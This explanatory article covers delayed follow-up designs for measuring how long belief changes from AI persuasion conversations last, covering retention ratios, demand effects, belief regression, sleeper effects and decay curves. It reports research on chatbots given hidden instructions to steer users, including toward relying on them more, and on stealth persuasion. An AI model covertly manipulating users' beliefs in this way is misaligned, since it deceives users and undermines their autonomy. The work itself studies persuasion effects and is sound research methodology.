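# Delayed follow-up designs for measuring lasting effects of AI conversations on belief

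## What a delayed follow-up measures

In a delayed follow-up, researchers ask participants the same questions again some time after an experiment has ended. In research on AI persuasion, the experiment is a conversation with a chatbot, the questions usually concern how strongly a person believes a claim or supports a policy, and the delay runs from days to months. Researchers use the follow-up to find out how much of the change caused by the conversation remains.

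In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk to a large language model instructed to persuade them of a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. A month later, the researchers asked participants from the first of their three experiments to rate the statements once more, and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

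A person's rating before the conversation is the baseline, t0. Their rating right after the conversation, in the same session, is the immediate outcome, t1. Their rating after the delay, when the researchers contact them again, is the follow-up outcome, t2.

Random assignment means that chance decides which conversation a person gets. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody measured. An election or scandal in the following month reaches both groups. If their average beliefs still differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. The persuasive effect is the mean belief in the group that had the persuasive conversation minus the mean belief in the control group, usually in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

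A control group can do nothing between the two ratings. An active control is stricter because the control group also talks to an AI, but about something unrelated. Typing to a machine for ten minutes, getting bored with the survey, or answering the same question twice could each shift a rating. With an active control, both groups go through all of this, but only the treatment group is exposed to the persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of AI dialogues that weaken belief in conspiracy theories, randomly assigned control participants to one of three topics (the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs as companions) so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities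 of any one topic.

### A worked example

Take an invented experiment on whether a city should charge cars for entering its centre. These are the average ratings:

| | Baseline (t0) | Immediate outcome (t1) | Follow-up outcome (t2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 60 | 54 |
| Unrelated conversation (active control) | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | 10 | 3 |

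The persuasive effect is 10 points right after the conversation and 3 points a month later. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one gives the retention ratio:

$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{\text{effect at } t_2}{\text{effect at } t_1} = \frac{54-51}{60-50} = 0.3$$

The immediate and delayed effects have to be measured in the same people. Suppose the conversation moved the whole sample by 10 points at t1, but moved the half who later answered the second invitation by only 6. If the effect in that half is 3 points a month later, retention is 0.5, but dividing by the whole sample's 10 points would give 0.3. For their 2025 estimate, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore kept only participants with both outcomes. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, they likewise recomputed the immediate effect among the participants who returned.

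A ratio of 0.3 doesn't show how the lasting change is distributed across participants. If everyone initially shifted by 10 points, the average remaining shift is 3 points whether each person kept 3 points or three in ten kept all 10 and the rest returned to where they began.

The lasting effect is the treated group's change minus the control group's change over the same period. The treated group rose 4 points, from 50 before the persuasive conversation to 54 a month later. The control group rose by 1 point over the same month without any persuasion, and the treated group would presumably have done so too, so the conversation accounts for the other 3 points. Ignoring the control group would put the effect at 4 points and retention at 0.4 (4 out of 10). The error is only one point here because the invented drift is small. If a news story had lifted the control group to 54, the effect would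 have been zero, and if events had pulled it down to 46, the effect would have been 8.

Drift can also come from how researchers choose participants. To study believers, Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their own conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some people reach such a threshold because they happen to answer a little higher than usual that day, and the next time they answer closer to their usual level. In a before-and-after comparison, this regression to the mean looks just like successful debunking. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1.4 points in the control group, which leaves an effect of about 13 points. Drift was minor in that case, but the two ratings came from a single session, and drift could be larger over a month.

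### What an immediate rating mixes together

The control group deals with whatever would have happened anyway. It does not settle what the treated group's new rating consists of.

Somebody who moves a slider from 50 to 60 right after a conversation may have revised the belief, which is the change researchers want to measure. They may also be answering with the arguments still fresh in mind. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation, so participants had just read far more about one side of the case than the other. They may be politely giving the answer the researchers seem to want. Or they may remember answering 50 a few minutes earlier and not want to seem inconsistent.

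A delay mainly reduces the effect of the arguments being fresh in people's minds. After a month, people have to answer from whatever they have retained, which competes with everything else they have heard since.

Politeness is harder to rule out. Participants who guess the hypothesis may answer so as to confirm it, which social scientists call an experimenter demand effect. An active control does not cancel this effect, because people who chatted about cats don't know which way the researchers expect their ratings to move. A delay probably weakens it, but the same researchers ask the same question at follow-up, and participants who remember the first session can again give the answer they think the researchers want.

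Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell participants the purpose outright, which should make those who are eager to please shift their answers further. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, tried this with more than 12,000 participants in replications of five political science designs. Knowing what the researchers intended did not change the effects, and even paying participants to go along with it did not consistently produce demand effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, similarly concludes that good design is normally enough.

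There is no sign that AI conversations are an exception. When Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the persuasive intent made the AI less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues. Participants trying to please the researchers would have changed their answers more after the disclosure. But a warning also puts people on their guard, and their resistance could mask some desire to please.

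At first, participants' wish to seem consistent keeps their second rating close to their first, which hides some of the change. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested these designs on six classic political science studies and found that asking the same question before and after introduced little bias and slightly weakened the effects. A month later, people are less likely to remember their exact baseline rating, so it influences their answer less. But a participant who does remember the first session may now try to match the rating they gave at the end of it, the 60, which would inflate the effect measured at follow-up.

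Delaying the follow-up does not help if the rating doesn't measure what it appears to. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated a statement written by an AI, which often included evidence they had cited. A participant could rate the statement lower because one piece of evidence had been discredited, yet still believe in the conspiracy, both that day and a month later. Costello and colleagues checked for this by leaving the personal evidence out of the statement for one group. Belief fell by 13.3 points in that group, so such narrow concessions do not explain their result.

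A low retention ratio does not show that the immediate ratings were insincere. An effect would fall from 10 points to 3 if 7 of the points had been politeness, but also if all 10 had been sincere and most of the new belief had since faded. The remaining 3 points need not come from remembering the conversation, since some people will have looked up the subject afterwards or argued about it with a friend. With random assignment, the estimated effect of the conversation rightly includes the effects of these later activities, because the conversation prompted them.

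### Persistence, accumulation and behaviour

Whether the effect of one conversation lasts is a narrow question, and it is easy to run it together with two others.

A study of repeated conversations can test whether their effects add up without testing whether they last. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The eight weeks were the period of exposure, so a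 follow-up would need a further period without persuasion after the last conversation.

A retention ratio alone is not enough to work out how the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If each monthly conversation added 10 points, and 30% of the running total survived until the next one, the effect right after a conversation would climb to about 14 points and stay there. If each later conversation only restored the first one's effect, the peak would stay at 10 points.

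The other question is whether a changed belief alters what people do later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in 14,779 British adults. In the second experiment, persuasion raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (the correlation was 0.05). Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

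A belief rating is therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, however long researchers wait to collect it. Those signatures also came minutes after the conversation, so they don't show whether it affected later behaviour. Testing that requires measuring behaviour after a delay. Hackenburg and colleagues did this by offering people a new decision about giving to charity some four and a half months after a fundraising chat, and they detected no remaining effect.

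Most experiments on AI persuasion have no delayed follow-up. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave their views only before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) took three belief ratings, but the third followed a debriefing in the same session, so it measures the effect of the debriefing, not of time.

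Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, list as a limitation that they did not measure whether belief shifts lasted over hours, days or weeks. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing, and rated a related belief on a 0 to 100 slider before and after the conversation. In some conditions, the model had hidden instructions to steer them, for instance towards relying on it more. The researchers put distractor questions at the start and open-ended reflections at the end to guard against answers that came from priming or compliance, but they leave open whether they had recorded "durable attitude revision or transient compliance".

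## Why changed beliefs fade or last

Psychologists were studying how persuasion wears off long before chatbots existed. Most of their evidence comes from simpler experiments, in which people read a correction or a message, rate their beliefs, and rate them again later. Several mechanisms could explain the results, and they imply different outcomes at follow-up.

### Forgetting the correction

When people learn that something they believed is false, their belief usually drops at once, then creeps back up over the following weeks. This return is called belief regression. A common explanation is that two kinds of memory fade at different rates. Familiarity, the quick sense of having come across a claim before, outlasts recollection, which is slower and brings back details such as who made the claim and whether anybody disproved it. After a few weeks, a person may recognise the claim that Mozart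 makes babies cleverer without recalling that it is a myth, and people tend to believe claims that feel familiar.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, had 93 students rate their belief in 20 myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. After each rating, the students read either a bare statement that the claim was true or false, or one with three or four sentences of explanation. One group rated the claims again immediately, another after half an hour and another after a week. Belief in the myths fell and was still low after half an hour, but by a week it had partly recovered, while belief in the facts held steady. A second experiment with 109 adults over 50 found the same pattern, and by three weeks belief in the facts had fallen too. The effects of detailed explanations lasted longer than those of bare statements, though at the longer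 delays people aged 65 and over no longer benefited from the added detail.

Those experiments fit the forgetting explanation, but their participants were not asked whether they remembered the corrections. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) asked this in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. Their 612 American participants rated their belief in 16 false and 16 true statements, and about two thirds of them then read a short explanation of why each statement was false or true. Immediately afterwards and a month later, these participants rated their belief again and said whether the researchers had told them each statement was true or false.

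Right after the corrections, people believed 12% of the false statements. A month later they believed 27%. Most of the rise came from people who believed a statement and misremembered it as one the researchers had called true. These cases went from 4% to 16% of all answers. Cases in which someone remembered the correction but believed the statement anyway went from 7% to 6%, so the rise did not come from people finding the corrections they remembered less convincing.

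The researchers also calculated how far each person's belief had drifted back:

$$b = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{t_0 - t_1}$$

Someone who starts at 8, drops to 2 after the correction and is at 5 a month later has regained 3 of the 6 points, so *b* is 0.5. A value of 0 means the whole change lasted, and 1 means the belief is back at baseline. The index is roughly one minus the retention ratio, except that it compares people with their own earlier answers and leaves out the control group. Memory at one month correlated with the index at 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people, or 66% after the researchers corrected for the unreliability of both measures.

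A correlation like this can also arise because belief affects memory. Someone who has come to believe a statement again may infer that the researchers called it true. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the answers, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this explanation. Better evidence would come from changing how well people remember a correction and measuring whether their beliefs change too.

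Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, came closer to doing that by varying the format of corrections. One format repeated a headline's false detail (for example, that petrol prices rose 25%) and labelled it false. Another gave only the true detail (15%). A third showed the false detail and then the true one. In one experiment, 351 people rated the headlines again after a week, and in another, 369 did so after a month.

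Immediately after the corrections, labelling the false detail worked as well as showing both details, and both formats beat giving only the true detail. A month later, showing both details clearly worked best, and labelling the false detail did no better than giving only the true one. An immediate test alone would have missed this difference. In every format, belief in the corrected headlines rose again over the month but stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. People saw the correction with both details for 16 seconds and the others for 8, so it may have lasted better simply because they had longer to study it.

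Remembering a correction does not always help people judge what is true. In Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, adding a graph helped people remember fact-checks but did not consistently help them tell accurate headlines from misleading ones. Adding a graph with a multiple-choice question did help them tell the difference, both immediately and four weeks later. It did not reduce belief regression, so the benefit at four weeks came from the larger initial improvement.

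If forgetting is the main cause of fading, participants who can still say what they learned should keep more of the belief change at follow-up than those who can't. Researchers can easily check this by adding a memory question after the final belief rating.

### Relying on information known to be false

People sometimes remember a correction but still use the false information when they reason, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, gave people a news report blaming a wildfire on arson, then an article explaining that a fallen, rotten power pole had started it. In experiments like this, people often still rely on the discredited cause when they answer questions about the event. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies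 with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average (a correlation of 0.05 in size) but not zero. They also found that corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) sets out two leading explanations for why a claim can still influence people after it is corrected. The first is that people want a complete account of what happened. If a newspaper says that a footballer missed a match because he failed a drug test, and then withdraws the claim, readers have no other explanation for his absence, so they keep the old one. The second is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind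 automatically because it is familiar, while retrieving the correction takes effort.

Under the memory explanation, a correction weakens with delay because people become less able to recollect it while the false claim stays familiar. Under the missing-reason explanation, delay matters less than whether the correction offers another cause for the event. Saying that a fallen pole started a fire should therefore correct the belief more durably than saying only that the fire wasn't arson, even if people remember both corrections equally well.

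Correcting a myth rarely leaves people believing it more than they did at first, although psychologists once worried that repeating the myth would eventually have this effect by making it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports substantial evidence against the effect, even after a week and among people who had read the correction while distracted. Wahlheim and colleagues did find belief above baseline for some headlines whose corrections people failed to recognise, but selecting the cases with the worst memory also selects the people and headlines for which the correction never registered. Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim (2022), in *Recalling fake news during real news corrections*, describe a similar split in memory for news. Recalling the false version while reading the correction helps people remember the true one if they later recollect that a correction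 took place, and makes it harder if they don't.

People may also remember a correction and reject it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which a report of a minibus accident first called the passengers elderly and then said they were not. More than 40% of the people who remembered the correction did not believe it, and they relied on the original detail about as much as people who received no correction.

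A direct belief rating at follow-up could miss some of this influence, so Swire and colleagues also asked indirect questions. To measure belief in the myth that liars give themselves away physically, they asked what percentage of lies FBI detectives can catch by watching for physical signs. Answers to the indirect questions had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with the direct ratings and drifted back in the same way, so the direct ratings would have been enough in that experiment.

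### Thinking it through

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, how long a change in belief lasts depends on how much people thought when they made it. "Elaboration" means weighing the arguments and connecting them with what one already knows. People who are able and motivated to do this take the central route. Others take the peripheral route and rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Both routes can initially change a rating by the same amount, but the model predicts that change through the central route will last longer, resist counterarguments better and influence behaviour more.

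Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), in *Personality and Persuasion*, tested the prediction about persistence by comparing people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. Both groups had similarly favourable attitudes after seeing an advertisement, but days later those attitudes had faded less among people who enjoy thinking. In a second experiment, people who enjoy thinking also held on to a new belief better when given an opposing message. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may differ in other ways that matter, including memory.

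Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, objected that experiments on the model usually presented arguments as long, difficult text and facts about the speaker as a short line. The experiments may therefore have compared hard information with easy information rather than two ways of being persuaded. If so, thinking harder could still be linked to longer-lasting belief change, but a speaker's credentials could also have a lasting effect if people thought hard about them. Attempts to replicate one of the model's basic findings, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, have also had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large replication project, failed to reproduce it, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) succeeded with a design they considered more faithful to the theory.

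Research on corrections partly supports the idea. The multiple-choice question in Spearing and colleagues' experiment had a benefit, as one would expect if active thinking helps. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that people who had thought a lot about a claim before the study were no more or less prone to belief regression. This null result is only weak evidence against the model, because having thought about a topic before differs from thinking about the message at hand. They also found that people who were more surprised by the corrections regressed slightly less (a correlation of −0.11).

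If the model is right, immediate measurements will overstate the lasting effect of messages that impress people without making them think. Researchers could test this by randomly distracting some participants during the persuasive message and comparing how much of the belief change remains in each group at follow-up.

### When persuasion grows

The mechanisms so far explain only why an effect shrinks, but persuasion can also increase over time, which is called the sleeper effect. It can occur when people receive a message along with a reason to dismiss it (a discounting cue), such as the news that its source is unreliable. The cue initially weakens the message's effect. Later, the cue may become harder to recall while a strong message continues to have an effect (Albarracín, 2017).

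Suppose a message would raise belief by 10 points on its own, but a disclaimer cuts this to 4. A month later, people have forgotten the disclaimer, and the message still raises belief by 6 points. The retention ratio is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. The later effect can therefore exceed the immediate one, and a researcher who skipped the follow-up because the effect at t1 was only 4 points would underestimate the message's effect.

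Older research sometimes counted a narrowing gap between the effects of a message with and without a disclaimer as a sleeper effect, even when neither effect had risen. Suppose the effect without the disclaimer falls from 10 points to 6, while the effect with it stays at 4. The gap has narrowed from 6 points to 2, but persuasion has not grown in either group.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that such rises depend on particular conditions. Both the arguments and the discounting cue need a strong initial impact, because persuasion can rise later only if the arguments were convincing and the cue suppressed their effect at first. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after it. The order probably matters because people who distrust a source from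 the start argue with the message as they read, so it never persuades them.

The same process could undermine warning labels. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes how the "disputed" tag on a fake news story can become separated from the story in memory, so that readers who see the story again without the tag may believe it. This may happen quickly. *The continued influence effect and situation models* used a delay of only 45 minutes, which was expected to be long enough for the immediate influence of a source's credibility to disappear. People may also forget that a message came from a trustworthy source, and the message then loses the persuasiveness that trust added.

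### Refreshing the memory

If effects fade because people forget, reminding them should slow the fading. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested this for inoculation in five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation means warning people about misleading messages and showing them a weakened example, so that they can resist real ones later. A booster is another session some days afterwards.

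The fifth experiment used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The outcome was how much better people told manipulative posts from neutral ones than a control group did. Right after the video, measured in a larger sample that included the earlier video experiments, the advantage was 0.44 points. Twenty-nine days later, it depended on what people had watched in between:

| Booster after nine days | Advantage over the control group after 29 days |
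|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Video about the threat of misinformation | 0.38 |
| Original video again | 0.36 |
| Video repeating how to spot the technique | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that memory is the main influence on how long inoculation lasts, and that motivation plays a smaller part. Their evidence for memory is good but not entirely consistent. Rewatching the original video improved scores on a memory test at least as much as watching the video about the technique did, but it barely improved people's judgements of the posts. The video about the threat didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment can't show what effect greater motivation would have had.

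Even a light reminder can help a correction last. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks. The effects began to weaken after about five to seven days, according to *Lessons learned*, an account of the same research from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Some participants received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, and they held on to the correction for up to two weeks, even though the reminders did not repeat the fact-check.

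Unplanned reminders can affect what a follow-up measures. A news story on the same subject may bring the conversation back to mind, and so may the researchers' own questions. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which the benefits of an inoculation game had worn off after two months, but lasted three months among people who were tested repeatedly.

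### Competing messages

During a month's delay, participants also hear opposing arguments. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people opposing political messages separated by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the more recent message because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. Those who had formed a considered opinion as they read the first message tended to keep that opinion, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

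In their first experiment, Maertens and colleagues had participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, then showed them a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, either immediately or about 8 or 29 days later. Without the text, the petition lowered people's estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%. When people read the text immediately beforehand, their estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. The text's advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations when the petition followed immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29. A belief can therefore become easier to overturn as time passes, and an ordinary follow-up will miss this if participants encounter no opposition.

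An effect can also shrink without anybody changing their mind back. Suppose a conversation raises average support for a policy from 50 to 60, and over the next month newspapers publish the same arguments for everyone to read. The treated group, which already knows the arguments, stays at 60, while the control group rises from 50 to 57, so the effect falls from 10 points to 3. Researchers should report both groups' average ratings at each measurement, as well as the difference between them, so that readers can see when an effect has shrunk because the control group changed.

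### What a long conversation with an AI might engage

Participants in these experiments read headlines, watched videos or studied short texts rather than arguing with an AI, so applying the results to AI conversations is an inference.

Detail probably helps a correction last. An AI that explains why a claim is wrong is giving a correction like the longer explanations in Swire and colleagues' experiments. If it also says what is true instead, its correction resembles the most durable format. A dry, factual style should not make the correction less effective. Ecker and colleagues tested 2,279 people, some immediately and some after two days, and found that corrections in story form worked no better than factual ones.

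But the detailed explanations in those experiments were only a few sentences long, and each addressed a single myth. A persuasive AI can make dozens of claims in one conversation, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, and hardly anyone will remember them all a month later. If a changed belief depends on remembering particular facts, much of the effect should disappear, and what remains should be found mostly in people who still recall some of those facts. If people instead update their overall opinion as they read, the new opinion could last after they forget the facts behind it. Asking participants at follow-up which arguments they remember would help distinguish these possibilities.

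Conversation may also make people think harder than reading does, since they have to state their views and the AI answers their particular objections, and that would favour lasting change. But people who get several hundred words per reply may skim them and conclude that the AI must be right because it gives so many facts, which is the peripheral route. Belief ratings taken immediately after the conversation would look the same in either case.

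A sleeper effect is most plausible when people learn after a convincing conversation that they should not have trusted it, for instance because the model had hidden instructions. Warnings given beforehand are less likely to produce one. In Costello and colleagues' study, an advance warning barely reduced the AI's effect, so there was little suppressed persuasion to return later.

Competing messages should matter most on prominent political questions, where participants will hear both sides again within days. On an obscure question, they may hear nothing more until the researchers contact them again, in which case forgetting would be the main threat to the effect.

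## How fast effects decay and when to measure them

An effect that has halved after a week may be nearly gone after two months, or it may have stopped shrinking. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single follow-up at one week. They need enough follow-ups to work out which decay curve applies (the formula for the share of the immediate effect that remains after each delay).

### Three decay curves

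In the formulas below, *t* is the time since the conversation and *R*(*t*) is the share of the effect that remains, starting at 1 at the immediate outcome.

The simplest curve is exponential decay:

$$R(t) = \exp(-kt)$$

Here *k* is the decay rate, and exp(−*kt*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*kt*. The effect shrinks by the same proportion in every period of equal length. If half remains after 10 days, a quarter remains after 20 and an eighth after 30. The half-life, the time the effect takes to halve, is about 0.69 divided by *k*.

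Under a power law, the losses slow down:

$$R(t) = (1+t)^{-b}$$

The exponent *b* sets how steeply the effect falls. With *t* in days and *b* at 0.5, the effect halves in 3 days, but the next halving takes another 12 days and the one after that another 48. The effect keeps shrinking towards zero, but so slowly that researchers might still detect it years later.

The unit of time affects the shape of a power-law curve, because the 1 added to *t* means one day if *t* is in days and one month if *t* is in months. With exponential decay, switching from days to months only rescales *k*. A fuller version of the power law, (1 + *t*/τ)<sup>−*b*</sup>, has an explicit time scale τ (tau), which researchers can either fix in advance or estimate.

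The remaining curve is exponential decay to a floor:

$$R(t) = c + (1-c)\exp(-kt)$$

In this model, a share *c* of the effect never fades, and the rest decays exponentially at rate *k*. If *c* is 0.3 and the fading part has a half-life of 10 days, 65% of the effect remains after 10 days, 48% after 20 and 31% after 60. None of the three curves can rise, so none can describe a sleeper effect.

A decay curve that fits the group average may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose a conversation moves everyone equally far, and each person's change then decays exponentially, but faster in some people than in others. The fast forgetters soon contribute little to the average, so it increasingly reflects the slow forgetters and falls more and more slowly. If the individual rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative) with shape *b* and scale 1, the average,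 as a share of the initial change, is exactly the power curve (1 + *t*)<sup>−*b*</sup>. If some people's change never fades, the average levels off above zero.

### From forgetting to persuasion

These formulas come from the study of memory. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed how much faster he could relearn them. Relearning saved about 58% of the original time after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. The savings fell more in the first hour than in the rest of the month. Exponential decay can't produce that pattern, because a curve that drops to 44% within an hour would be near zero by the next day. In 1991 the psychologists John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen compared several formulas on data from people and pigeons, and found that a power law described forgetting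 better than an exponential curve did.

Political scientists later applied the forgetting formulas to persuasion. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) took their formulas from Rubin and Wenzel's 1996 review of forgetting research. They included the exponential curve because researchers use it so widely, although it was not among the best performers in the review. Hill, Lo and colleagues knew of no comparable review for persuasion. The same curves may not apply to it, since a person can keep an opinion after forgetting the facts behind it.

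### Measured decay in human persuasion

Hill and colleagues applied the formulas to television advertising in the 2000 American presidential election. They used telephone interviews with about 12,000 people from the start of September to election day, and matched each interview to the advertisements broadcast in that person's area over the previous six weeks. New people answered every day, so earlier interviews could not affect later answers. Per viewing, advertisements shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those from the preceding six weeks.

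Their estimate of the half-life depended heavily on which curve they fitted. From the same interviews, the exponential curve gave 11 days and the power law gave 2, while the paper's headline figure is about 4. The interviews were also weak evidence for choosing between the curves. Despite the large sample, the results were less than four times as probable under the best-fitting curve as under the exponential one. The curves gave roughly similar estimates at six weeks, when 5% to 10% of an advertisement's effect remained. A half-life is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which curve produced it.

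In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, advertising effects faded faster, with half-lives of one to two days and no sign of an effect after about five days. But few of those races had much early advertising, so the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect. Because campaigns choose where and when to advertise, the researchers adjusted for party loyalty, weekly news and local campaigning, but such adjustments are less reliable than random assignment.

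A randomised experiment found equally rapid fading. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, which spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising as part of the experiment. The start date and volume of television advertising were randomised across media markets, and a daily telephone poll tracked opinion. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the advertisements improved Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they aired. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

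Effects this brief can still matter if people act before the effects fade. Hill and colleagues also analysed actual votes by county in 2000, and found that an advertisement seen the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one seen earlier.

The effects of newspaper opinion pieces last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,567 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read one of five published pieces arguing for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax, or read nothing. They then answered the same policy questions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The pieces initially moved opinion on their own subject by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. About half of this effect remained after 10 days and nearly as much after 30 days,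 when 69% of participants were still answering.

The researchers had expected the decline to continue and called the result a "hockey stick". They suggest that the immediate effect came partly from the opinion piece bringing certain considerations to mind, which wears off within days, and partly from information that readers keep. That would produce exponential decay to a floor. Without a floor, an exponential curve that passes through 50% at day 10 would fall to about 13% by day 30, and a power law in days would fall to 37%. But two follow-ups are just enough to fit a curve with a floor, so there is no third one to check it against, and an effect that holds steady from day 10 to day 30 may still fall over a year.

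The effects of door-to-door conversations have lasted longer still. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied canvassers in Miami who spent about ten minutes encouraging voters to see things from a transgender person's point of view. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead. Of the 501 people who came to the door, about 400 answered each follow-up survey; the surveys began 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months later. In every survey, the voters who had discussed transgender people were more accepting of them than the control group.

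However, the researchers did not measure the effect immediately after the conversations. The surveys would have missed any loss in the first two days, so they can show that an effect lasted three months but not what share of the original effect remained. The study also shows why the questions must stay the same in every survey. At 3 days and 3 weeks, the conversations appeared to have no effect on support for a law against discrimination. At 6 weeks, the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and an effect of 0.36 points appeared on a seven-point scale, which on a graph would look like persuasion growing with time.

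The effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks. Researchers surveyed the same people several times in the United States and Great Britain. In the second survey, they randomly assigned participants to read four fact-checks (for example, of the claim that antibiotics cure COVID-19) or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks immediately lowered belief in the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Great Britain. By the next survey, the researchers could not detect an effect in either country.

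The fact-checks may have had no lasting effect, but the surveys would also have missed one that was 10% or 15% of the immediate effect. The researchers calculated that their results were compatible with lasting reductions of up to roughly a quarter of the immediate effect in the United States and a third in Great Britain.

Together, these studies suggest that most of the decay tends to happen early and that what happens afterwards varies a lot. They aren't enough alone to rank kinds of message by durability, because they differ in topic, message length and how soon the first measurement came.

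### Extrapolating from one month to ten

Two follow-ups of AI conversations show how much the choice of decay curve matters. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. In their 2026 experiments, 14% remained after a median of ten months. The calculation below predicts the ten-month figure from the one-month figure alone. Neither paper links the two results in this way, and the people, issues and AI models differed between the two sets of experiments.

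For the exponential curve, 40% at one month means a half-life of about 23 days. Ten months is ten such periods in a row, so the prediction is 0.4 multiplied by itself ten times:

$$R(10) = 0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$$

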